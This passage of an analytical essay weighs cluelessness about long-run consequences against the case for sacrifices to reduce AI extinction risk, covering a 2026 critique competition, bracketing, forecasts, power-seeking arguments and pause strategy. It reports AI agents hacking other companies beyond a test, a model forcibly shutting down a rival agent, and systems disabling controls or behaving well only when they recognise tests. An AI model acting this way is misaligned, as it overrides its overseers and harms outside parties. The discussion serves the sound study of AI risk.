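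This defends ordinary decisions only as ways to reach ordinary goals. Insulating the pipe is a good way to avoid a repair bill, but on DiGiovanni's view the homeowner probably can't say whether it is better for the whole universe. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply from August 2026, likens such worries to radical scepticism, the doubt that an external world exists. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, they would have almost no beliefs left. The comparison is a little harsh, because DiGiovanni asks only for a reason to favour one act, not a proof. But it raises the question of why a sincere and careful judgement that human extinction would be bad shouldn't count as a reason.

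Jim Buhler makes a related point with a series of imaginary choices. The first is whether to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction would be bad can decline without worrying about side effects. The next is whether to stop a superintelligence from trying to kill everyone. Stopping it could conceivably do harm, because the attack might have failed anyway and taught the survivors to be careful, but this seems unlikely. A later choice is whether to lobby the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That might take attention away from AI or alarm a rival state. The case for acting becomes more doubtful with each choice, and no one can say exactly where it fails. Buhler suspects that it fails before any choice that people really face. But a company that catches its own AI system disabling the controls on it would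 face a choice much closer to the second than to the lobbying.

### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* offered prizes of up to $2,500, and up to $50,000 for an entry good enough to change the debate. Writers could attack a premise, deny that the conclusion followed, or accept the conclusion and explain what to do next.

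Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition received 76 essays and that the judges did not award the large prize. The judges saw promise in the winning entries but had not significantly changed their minds. They were hardly neutral: the panel was DiGiovanni himself, his collaborator Jesse Clifton, and Mogensen, whose paper on cluelessness reaches a similar conclusion. Their verdict shows that people who know the argument well still believe it, but it is weaker evidence for the argument than the same verdict from outsiders would have been.

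Elliott Thornley won first prize with a case about coin flips. In it, someone is so clueless about a claim X that their credence ranges from below 1% to above 99%. They can save one life for certain, save 100 lives if X is true, or save 100 if X is false. Neither gamble is better than saving one life for certain on every probability function, because each could have less than a 1% chance of success. But they can flip a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. This saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so it is better than saving one on every function. At least one act is therefore better than another on DiGiovanni's own terms.

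Thornley generalises this by arguing that if no reasonable probability function gives an act the highest expected value, some random mixture of other acts has a higher expected value on all of them. He therefore advises people to choose an act that comes out best on at least one reasonable function, which in practice could be their own best guess. His example of an act to avoid is giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish, since no amount of reflection would show that $5 does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. This example is weaker than the coin flip, because failing to do more good than both other amounts doesn't show that the $5 gift is worse than either.

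In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Clifton calls the argument neat but says that being best on one function is very weak support. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule permits both staying and leaving. It can rule out some pointless acts, but it doesn't settle the disagreement that most people in the field care about.

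Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, shared second prize. He objects to a rule that lets one dissenting probability function overrule all the others. Imagine that a group of people face a lifetime of torture, and that the expected effect of some act ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The rule can't rank this act above doing nothing. Vinding would let justification come in degrees. One simple measure, for a range that includes zero, is

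(lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

which runs from −1 for a clearly bad act to +1 for a clearly good one. The bednets in the last section were worth between −1 and +3 lives, so they score 2/4, or 0.5. When the population effect was a hundred times larger, the range was −199 to +201, and the score drops to 0.005.

Vinding treats the formula as an illustration and defends only the general idea. DiGiovanni doubts that it helps, because the ends of the range may be too vague for anyone to say which is further from zero. His AI case supports this doubt, since the six totals given above run from −0.0122 to +0.0058 and score about −0.36, even though the middle of the underlying ranges favoured the project. Clifton adds that including the same unrelated consequences in two acts can reverse how the measure ranks them. But neither objection removes the serious problem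 that the torture case raises for the rule DiGiovanni and Mogensen use.

### Learning by acting

*The Learning Trap*, another entry, tested the argument with computer simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the code and text for a human entrant. The entry did not reach the judges' shortlist, but it separates situations that people tend to conflate in the verbal debate.

The first simulation gives each agent 500 turns. On each turn the agent can try one of ten projects or choose a safe option worth zero. The projects have fixed values drawn at random around zero, so about half do harm, and trying one gives noisy evidence of its value. One agent has precise credences. Two others share the same imprecise credences but respond to them differently. The cautious one acts only if a project looks good on every probability function, and the free picker chooses at random among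 the options the evidence hasn't ruled out.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent gained about 661 units on average and the free picker about 670, which is no real difference. The cautious agent gained nothing because it never acted. Its initial estimate for every project ran from −1.5 to +1.5, so it took the safe option, learned nothing and had the same estimates on the next turn. This was predictable from the design, so the free picker's success is more informative. By trying options, it cut the number it couldn't choose between from eleven to fewer than two within 100 turns.

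The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values, has no evidence that favours either, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess earned an average of 0.001, the same as flipping a coin and within the margin of error of zero. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about choices like this.

The last model, which needs only algebra, asks whether it is worth exploring something unfamiliar. Staying at home pays one unit per turn. Going out pays two per turn if the new territory is good. If it is bad, the explorer loses 50 units and one turn's pay and then goes home. Over T turns, exploring gains T or loses 51, so it is worthwhile if the chance of good territory is greater than

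51/(T + 51).

This threshold is 34% for 100 turns and 9% for 500. Someone whose credence in good territory runs from 15% to 90% can't rank the options over 100 turns, but over 500 turns, exploring is better on every probability function.

DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended the cautious agent's habit of doing nothing. He also pointed out that nobody knows how many turns humanity has. In the model, exploring is better across the whole 15% to 90% range only if there are at least 290 turns, so someone who thinks there could be anywhere from 100 to 500 still can't conclude that exploring is better across that range. The model's explorer also learns everything that matters from a single visit, whereas real research reveals only some considerations.

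AI safety work partly resembles each of the first two simulations. Researchers can try a control method on today's systems and see whether it fails, much as the free picker tries projects, but they get no feedback on how their work affects the next million years. The simulations therefore support experimenting with safety methods for their observable results, but they don't show that the far-future effects are positive.

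### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

Someone who accepts that nobody can judge an act's total consequences may still want to help people. In 2025 Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé proposed a way to do this, called bracketing, in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Using it means rejecting the normative premise, because an act can be preferable without any reason to think that its total consequences are better.

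In the simplest case, a donor sets aside the unclear effects of bednets on population and counts the children's lives they save, so bednets rank above a cause that saves nobody. The method tends to favour near-term benefits because people usually know much more about an act's effects on those alive today than on those who might live in a million years. DiGiovanni says that anyone who adopts it should arguably prioritise near-term causes.

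It matters how people set unclear effects aside. In the comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing means considering each person separately, dropping everyone for whom the effect is unclear, and adding up the effects on the others. Top-down bracketing means considering groups of people and following the verdict for the largest group on which the overall effect is clear.

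Suppose an act will certainly cost Ann one unit of welfare. If some claim X is true, Ben gains ten units and Cara loses five. If X is false, Cara gains ten and Ben loses five. Someone with no idea whether X is true can't tell which of them will gain, but knows that together they gain five. Top-down bracketing recommends the act, because the group of three gains four units. Bottom-up bracketing recommends against it, because Ann is the only person for whom the effect is clear, and she loses. The essay that shared second prize with Vinding's defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that altruism is concern for particular people rather than for a total. But it may seem perverse to turn down a certain gain for the group just because nobody knows which member will receive it.

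DiGiovanni helped devise bracketing but doubts that it will guide anyone in practice. The answer can change depending on whether people divide the world into persons, moments in people's lives, or regions of space and time. Some effects on distant individuals may also be clear enough to count. He thinks a donation for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If so, the effects on those people remain in the calculation, and the donor is clueless again.

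If bracketing works, it removes much of the difficulty from the AI control case. People no longer have to compare a rogue AI's civilisation with a human one, or with whatever aliens might build, because being killed by an AI is plainly bad for a person alive today. They can therefore ignore the values in DiGiovanni's table, but they still need the probabilities. His range for the project's effect on the chance of a rogue AI future runs from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. If the effect on people's chance of being killed is equally uncertain, bracketing sets that effect aside too.

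The procedure therefore still counts preventing deaths from AI as a reason for an act when people know that the act makes such deaths less likely. Shutting down a system that is disabling its controls meets this condition, but a grant for general AI research may not. The calculation for a long pause in AI development includes any deaths from delayed medicines as well as the deaths the pause prevents.

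Bracketing the far future also removes most of what distinguishes extinction from other disasters. In Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious calculation, the death of all eight billion people alive today would also prevent 10¹⁴ future lives, over ten thousand times as many. If those future lives are set aside, killing everyone is about eight times as bad as killing one billion people, and a disaster that leaves survivors deserves nearly as much attention as extinction.

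## How near and how predictable the risk from AI is

Someone who sets aside the far future still needs to know how likely AI is to kill people now alive, and whether a given act makes that less likely. Defenders of present sacrifice think these questions are much easier than questions about bednets and distant populations, because the danger from AI may arrive within years. For example, a government trying to stop an AI system from killing everyone by 2035 doesn't need to predict what the world will be like in the year 3000.

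### Three predictions

The case for acting on AI combines three predictions that people often treat as one. The first is how likely AI is to cause extinction if nobody does anything more to prevent it. The second is whether a particular pause, law or research grant lowers that probability. The third is what the following centuries will be like if humanity survives.

The nearness of the risk from AI helps most in predicting the danger. A forecaster looking ten years ahead can start from companies and AI systems that already exist, and can check early forecasts against events before the ten years are up.

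The nearness of the risk helps less in predicting whether a remedy will work. There are fewer steps between an act and its result, and lawmakers know which companies a new law would affect. But a law can have the opposite of its intended effect within a year, and a short deadline leaves less time to notice and correct the mistake.

Knowing that a risk is near hardly helps us predict what comes after it. Even if we knew that AI would threaten everyone by 2035, we wouldn't know whether later centuries would be safe, as the time of perils hypothesis requires, or how a human future would compare with the alternatives in DiGiovanni's AI example. People who care only about those alive today don't need to make this prediction. For them, cutting the chance of extinction within a decade from 10% to 9% saves about 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation. Anyone who multiplies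 the same cut by 10²⁴ future lives still has to predict the distant future.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an American economist, denies that anyone can predict even the danger. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he compares AI to the printing press. The press was well worth having, even though nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or the uses that Lenin, Hitler and Mao would make of print. Cowen thinks people can forecast the short-term effects of such a technology imperfectly, but can't forecast its medium-term effects.

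He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely. He says thoughtful people come to disagree because it is easier to describe how a civilisation might be destroyed than how all its parts might go on working together, so people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He doesn't oppose safety research, and has funded some of it.

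Cowen argues that uncertainty about AI isn't a reason to wait, even though few people would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, because keeping things as they are isn't an option. He thinks Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety without radical technological change, and that this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. If the United States holds back, he expects a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He therefore thinks people should go ahead with AI and get its benefits, which include help against other existential risks.

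### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, but it would be strange to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

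Alexander argues that counting the things the aliens could want doesn't show how likely they are to kill everyone. A defender of Cowen might list a hundred possibilities, such as trade, missionary work, science or settling Venus, and conclude that the probability of their killing everyone is 1%. But the possibilities needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of more. The same objection applies to Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely. Fifty routes to extinction with a probability of 0.2% each add up to 10% if no two of them can happen together.

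Another defence is that humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since it began farming and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander answers that about a dozen times, a species in the human family has given rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, determines the estimate here. Neither class fits AI well, because no earlier invention could make its own plans and no earlier species trained its successor.

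Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and challenged Cowen to give a number too. He is less convincing when he adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% probability. Like the principle of indifference that Lenman attacked, this rule gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Alexander criticises the same flaw in the list of alien motives. His 33% therefore has to come from his views about AI, not from uncertainty.

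Cowen gives good reasons to distrust detailed forecasts, but they don't show that extinction is improbable. A broad outcome can be predictable even when the details aren't. For example, we can predict that a professional football club will beat a school team without being able to predict the passes. This comparison helps pessimists only if they can show that AI will be far more capable than people and will act against them.

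### Does ignorance favour caution?

The starship example shows that ignorance is no reason to feel safe, but not that it is a reason to slow down. If nobody can foresee the results of building AI, the results of banning it are also hard to foresee. Cowen's case for going ahead has the same weakness, because it relies on medium-term predictions about AI's benefits, China and the failure of diplomacy.

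A better argument for caution is that extinction is permanent, whereas people who postpone a technology can usually build it later. But this doesn't always favour waiting. A passenger who knows nothing about a plane should wait if an engineer is coming to inspect it. If nobody is coming, the plane will be just as dangerous in an hour, and if the airport is on fire, waiting is the greater risk. Delaying AI is similarly worthwhile if people will use the time to learn how to make it safer and the delay doesn't create other dangers. Uncertainty about AI isn't evidence that either condition holds, so people need separate evidence for both.

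Some things about AI have also been more predictable than Cowen's comparison suggests. In a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander recalls that early language models couldn't work out that adding one trophy to a table with two makes three. He predicted in 2022 that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker was sceptical. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander concludes that we should expect each generation of models to be more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop just short of human ability. This is evidence about how capable AI will be, but it doesn't settle how AI will behave.

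### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. About a quarter of those who answered some version of the question put the chance at 25% or more. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts believes that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

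International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The table compares his figure with several others, including Ord's estimate for this century, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adopts.

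| Source of estimate | Date | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | This century | 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No limit | 10% |
| Scott Alexander | 2023 | Extinction | Not stated | 33% |
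| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | About 10% |

The 10% figure appears several times, but with different meanings. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is far more alarming than a 10% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of power at any time in the future. The estimates also may not be independent, since Hinton was commenting on the same figure that Hubinger had made public that month.

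Others avoid giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers extinction the most likely outcome.

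The same article quotes sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove such claims true or false. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily wipe people out with an engineered virus. Making one takes many delicate physical steps in the right order, and he thinks a single mistake would probably ruin the attempt. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI might trick people into doing the laboratory work.

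Khlaaf's objection is serious for anyone who relies on the exact numbers. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance in the next ten years and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives the decade, both can say they expected it. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should then be only about 52% confident in the first. But people can also observe earlier stages of the danger, such as AI systems deceiving their testers or breaking out of the computers meant to contain them. Forecasts of these events can be proved wrong, so they are a better guide to which forecasters deserve trust.

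### How soon

The same researchers can give forecasts decades apart for when AI will surpass people. Portfolio reports that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the year when it would be possible to automate every occupation. It isn't clear why the forecasts for two such similar milestones are 56 years apart.

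The forecast dates have also been getting earlier. In 2016, researchers expected machines to reach the first of these milestones in 2061. The forecast was 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

Some people in the industry fear a much earlier date. International Business Times Australia reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Whether the date is 2030 or 2042, most people now alive could expect to live to see it, so the danger still concerns the present generation. But if it is 2042, governments and technology have more than a decade to change, so the effects of a law passed today are much harder to predict.

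Even forecasts for a single year can be badly wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the change was due to help from AI itself. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by thezvi gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This supports Cowen's doubts about forecasting, but it isn't reassuring, because progress was faster than expected.

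### What current systems show

A review by METR helps to separate present danger from future danger. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in these models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

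Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The conclusion is still useful because it identifies what was keeping the risk low. If people are safe mainly because AI systems aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they become less safe as the systems improve, unless safeguards improve too. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

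Low risk in July 2026 is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years, but doesn't support it. Anyone who argues that capable systems could cause extinction also has to explain why those systems would use their abilities against people.

### Would AI seek power?

The best-known explanation for why an AI might seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and Greaves and MacAskill use it in their sketch of a takeover. Joe Carlsmith based a much-discussed argument on it, claiming that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and have strong incentives to do so, that making them safe will be much harder than making them look attractive to use, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power until humanity has permanently lost control.

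Thorstad disputes this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). He grants that power would be useful to many AI systems, but denies that they would therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

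One reason to believe this is that developers often reward the wrong behaviour. Researchers once trained an agent to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. Thorstad answers that modern language models understand instructions far better than such simple agents do. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused to infect anyone because that would cause needless harm.

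Another argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved, roughly, that an agent has more power when it has more options, and that keeping options open is best for most possible goals. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so avoiding it is better for most goals. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can reach ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and its goal gives each a different value at random. Shutdown is the best of the ten for 10% of such goals, so for the other 90% the agent does better by staying switched on.

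Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as counting different sheep. If there are 91 of these and still nine other end states, 91% of random goals favour entering Dreamland. Unless adding such states would make real AI systems safe, counting goals in this way tells us little about what those systems will do. Thorstad thinks real systems don't get their goals at random. Many possible sets of values favour robbing an old woman, but a person who would rather help her didn't get their values merely by luck. He also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

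These objections are strong against the theorem but weaker on training. GPT-4o's refusal shows that a model can say what is wrong, but it doesn't show that the model will always avoid doing it. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic had several AI agents compete for resources in a shared test environment, and its Claude Mythos 5 model forcibly shut down a rival agent. The L.A. Times reports that 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Neither case comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity, but both make it harder to rely on a model's moral understanding.

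AI could also be dangerous even if the claim Thorstad targets is false. A single sufficiently powerful system that sought power could be enough, even if most systems did not seek it. If each of fifty generations of AI had an independent 1% chance of producing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. Whether that system could succeed would depend partly on whether other AI systems helped people stop it. People could also use AI to build weapons even if no AI ever sought power.

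Thorstad's paper should lower the confidence of anyone who believed in the danger mainly because of instrumental convergence. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove what they need to, which doesn't establish that the danger is small. His demand for better arguments seems fair when the proposed sacrifice is large, but people don't usually wait for proof before taking precautions that require little sacrifice.

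### How a pause could backfire

Accepting that AI is dangerous doesn't settle what to do about it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. These researchers may be good judges of the technology, but the effects of a pause also depend on how rival companies and governments react.

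The main worry is that careful developers will pause and careless ones won't. Suppose that a careful company has a 60% chance of being first to build a superintelligence, which would then carry a 10% risk of extinction. Otherwise a careless company builds it with a 20% risk. The overall risk is

60% × 10% + 40% × 20% = 14%.

Suppose the careful company pauses for safety work that lowers its own risk to 8%. If the pause cuts its chance of finishing first to 55%, the overall risk falls to 13.4%. If the pause cuts that chance to 40%, the overall risk rises to 15.2%. With these invented figures, the pause raises the overall risk if the company's chance of finishing first drops below 50%. A pause that bound both companies equally would avoid this problem, so it matters a lot whether Cowen is right that international cooperation is impossible.

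*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints an October 2026 statement by Amodei that gives some evidence of what a company loses by delaying. He says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. In his view, this probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months, but gave many companies time to secure their computer systems. Holding back a finished model is different from pausing research, though, because the company can keep using the model internally.

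Amodei also argues that a responsible company influences the rest of the industry much more if it is at the frontier. He may be right, but any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can use this argument to justify going faster. If they all do, each may keep its position in the race but have less time for safety work. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had criticised Anthropic for its enormous spending on computing power and for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. So even a reasonable fear that a pause will backfire can weaken promises to pause.

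A weak national AI law may leave people with less protection than they had before by overriding state laws, even if every rule in it is sensible. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because so much state law would be lost.

Delaying superintelligence also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-aligned one might remove. McAleese separates risks that build up over time, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single dangerous step, such as creating the first superintelligence. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes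 add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, which is too little to justify hurrying.

Dangers that people create matter more. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about seven percentage points for everything else, or roughly 0.07 points a year. If McAleese's guess about research is right, a year's delay removes about fourteen times as much risk as it adds. But nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk. If a year of research lowers it by only 0.05 points, the delay makes humanity slightly less safe.

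McAleese also mentions war and a "hardware overhang" as factors that could make AI more dangerous. If a pause stops companies from training new models but not from buying chips, they will have a large stock of unused computing power when the pause ends. They could then train much more capable models very quickly, leaving researchers little time to study the steps in between. Limiting chip purchases as well as training would reduce this problem, but would need wider agreement and closer inspection.

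### What feedback can show

To test a safety method, researchers can put an AI system in a situation where it has something to gain by breaking a rule, add a safeguard and count how often it still breaks the rule. Even if the system passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Passing a thousand tests therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and at that rate a system that did a million similar tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

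The results are even less informative if the system knows it is being tested. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, only a hundred of the thousand tests give useful evidence. The limit on its failure rate then rises to about 3%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Such sudden changes would be a problem even if no model recognised tests, because researchers would still be using results from weaker systems to predict how stronger ones will behave.

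Testing can itself do harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* explains that developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see what it would do without them, and the model may then reach beyond the test environment. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of the news agency's reporting, reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Anthropic has since suspended many of its own tests that involve internet access, which makes accidents less likely but may also make the remaining tests less realistic.

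Despite these problems, feedback can improve a safety programme. Researchers can predict how a new model will behave before they test it, and check whether a safeguard that worked on one generation still works on the next. Repeated surprises would be a reason to slow down, and accurate predictions across several generations would be some evidence that the methods will keep working. A pause or a law is harder to judge this way, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without it. Governments can at least see whether other developers match a pause or overtake the company that paused, and they can write laws that let them change course when that happens.

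## Whether extinction by AI would end all value

Defenders of present sacrifice also reply that extinction is permanent, and this reply doesn't depend on how near the danger is. If AI kills everyone in 2035, there will be no people in the year one million, whatever happens in between.

### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill generalize this reply. They picture history as a path through the universe's possible states, and a persistent state is a region that the path takes an extremely long time to leave.

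An act can have predictable effects on the distant future if the world may soon settle into one of at least two persistent states, one of them is much better than another, and the act changes the odds of which it will be. Similarly, a light push to a ball on a ridge between two valleys decides where it will lie for years, but the same push would have no lasting effect on a ball already at the bottom of a valley.

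Greaves and MacAskill consider extinction the clearest example of a persistent state. Their argument also requires survival to be persistent, and they think it is, because they expect humanity to last for a very long time. Thorstad's model gives a reason to doubt this. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, preventing extinction now only postpones it by a few centuries.

### What permanence leaves out

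Human extinction would permanently end both human happiness and human misery. Even if humanity would otherwise have lasted, how much value would be lost also depends on what the missing lives would have been like.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case for preventing extinction assumes future people will, on average, have lives well worth living. If the average life were instead bad to the same degree, the same calculations would show equally large harms from preventing extinction. The permanence of extinction raises the stakes in either case.

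A simple example shows how much depends on this. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 100, and say there is an 80% chance that the future will be good if humanity survives. If a bad future is worth −100, survival is worth

80% × 100 − 20% × 100 = 60.

If a bad future is worth −400, survival is worth nothing on balance, and if it is worth −1,000, survival is worth −120. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point therefore gains 0.6 if survival is worth 60, gains nothing if survival is worth 0, and loses 1.2 if survival is worth −120.

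More generally, if a good future is worth G and a bad one −B, survival has positive expected value when the chance of a good future is greater than B/(G + B).

| How bad the bad future is, compared with how good the good one is | Chance of a good future needed |
|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 9% |
| Equally large | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Ten times as large | 91% |
| A hundred times as large | 99% |

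People who give extra weight to the worst outcomes need a still higher chance, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that this risk aversion could even give them reason to prefer extinction.

Some common intuitions give bad futures far more weight than good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a society of a hundred billion happy and free people. Many readers will feel that this society is close to the best possible, and that ten such societies would not be ten times better. But a society of people in agony does seem ten times worse if it is ten times larger. On this view, value has an upper limit but no lower limit. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems, so a chance of more than about one in 10²² that someone fills them all with suffering would make survival bad in expectation. The paper uses this result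 against people who appeal to an upper limit on value to defend giving priority to preventing extinction.

### Would the future be good?

Much of the writing about humanity's future describes what people could achieve, not what they probably will. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Ord likewise writes about humanity's potential without predicting that people will fulfill it. A pessimist can agree with both about the potential and still expect people to waste it.

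Others think the potential is irrelevant. Mogensen cites David Benatar, who holds that it would be better if there were no more people, or conscious life of any kind, and Todd May, who thinks people torment so many animals that we should seriously consider whether our extinction would be desirable. Schwitzgebel's dolphin argument, in which other species thrive once humans are gone, draws on a similar worry. Human extinction also needn't end animal life. An engineered pandemic, for example, would probably spare species only distantly related to us. Anyone who thinks animals matter therefore has to compare their lives with and without people.

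Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, try to make the whole estimate. They begin by imagining a civilisation like ours spreading through space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but for each person there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. Most farmed animals live on factory farms. In their model, the spread is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would tell us which rule is right.

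They then argue that better technology will let future people get more of what they want, and that far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer. Even if our descendants come to care about things that mean nothing to us, they are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want. So if somebody deliberately fills a galaxy with minds in either bliss or agony, bliss is more likely.

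This argument overlooks suffering that arises as a side effect. Farmers took up factory farming because people wanted cheap meat, and animals suffered as a result. A civilisation that used digital minds as tools might similarly make them miserable, even if nobody wanted them to suffer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value on many moral views, and is roughly neutral for someone who cares overwhelmingly about preventing suffering. Some of that value comes from also preventing disasters that humanity would survive in a worse condition, as work against pandemics and nuclear war does. They estimate that this benefit is worth about half as much as preventing extinction. They don't extend it to misaligned AI, which they think is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a disaster from which people recover.

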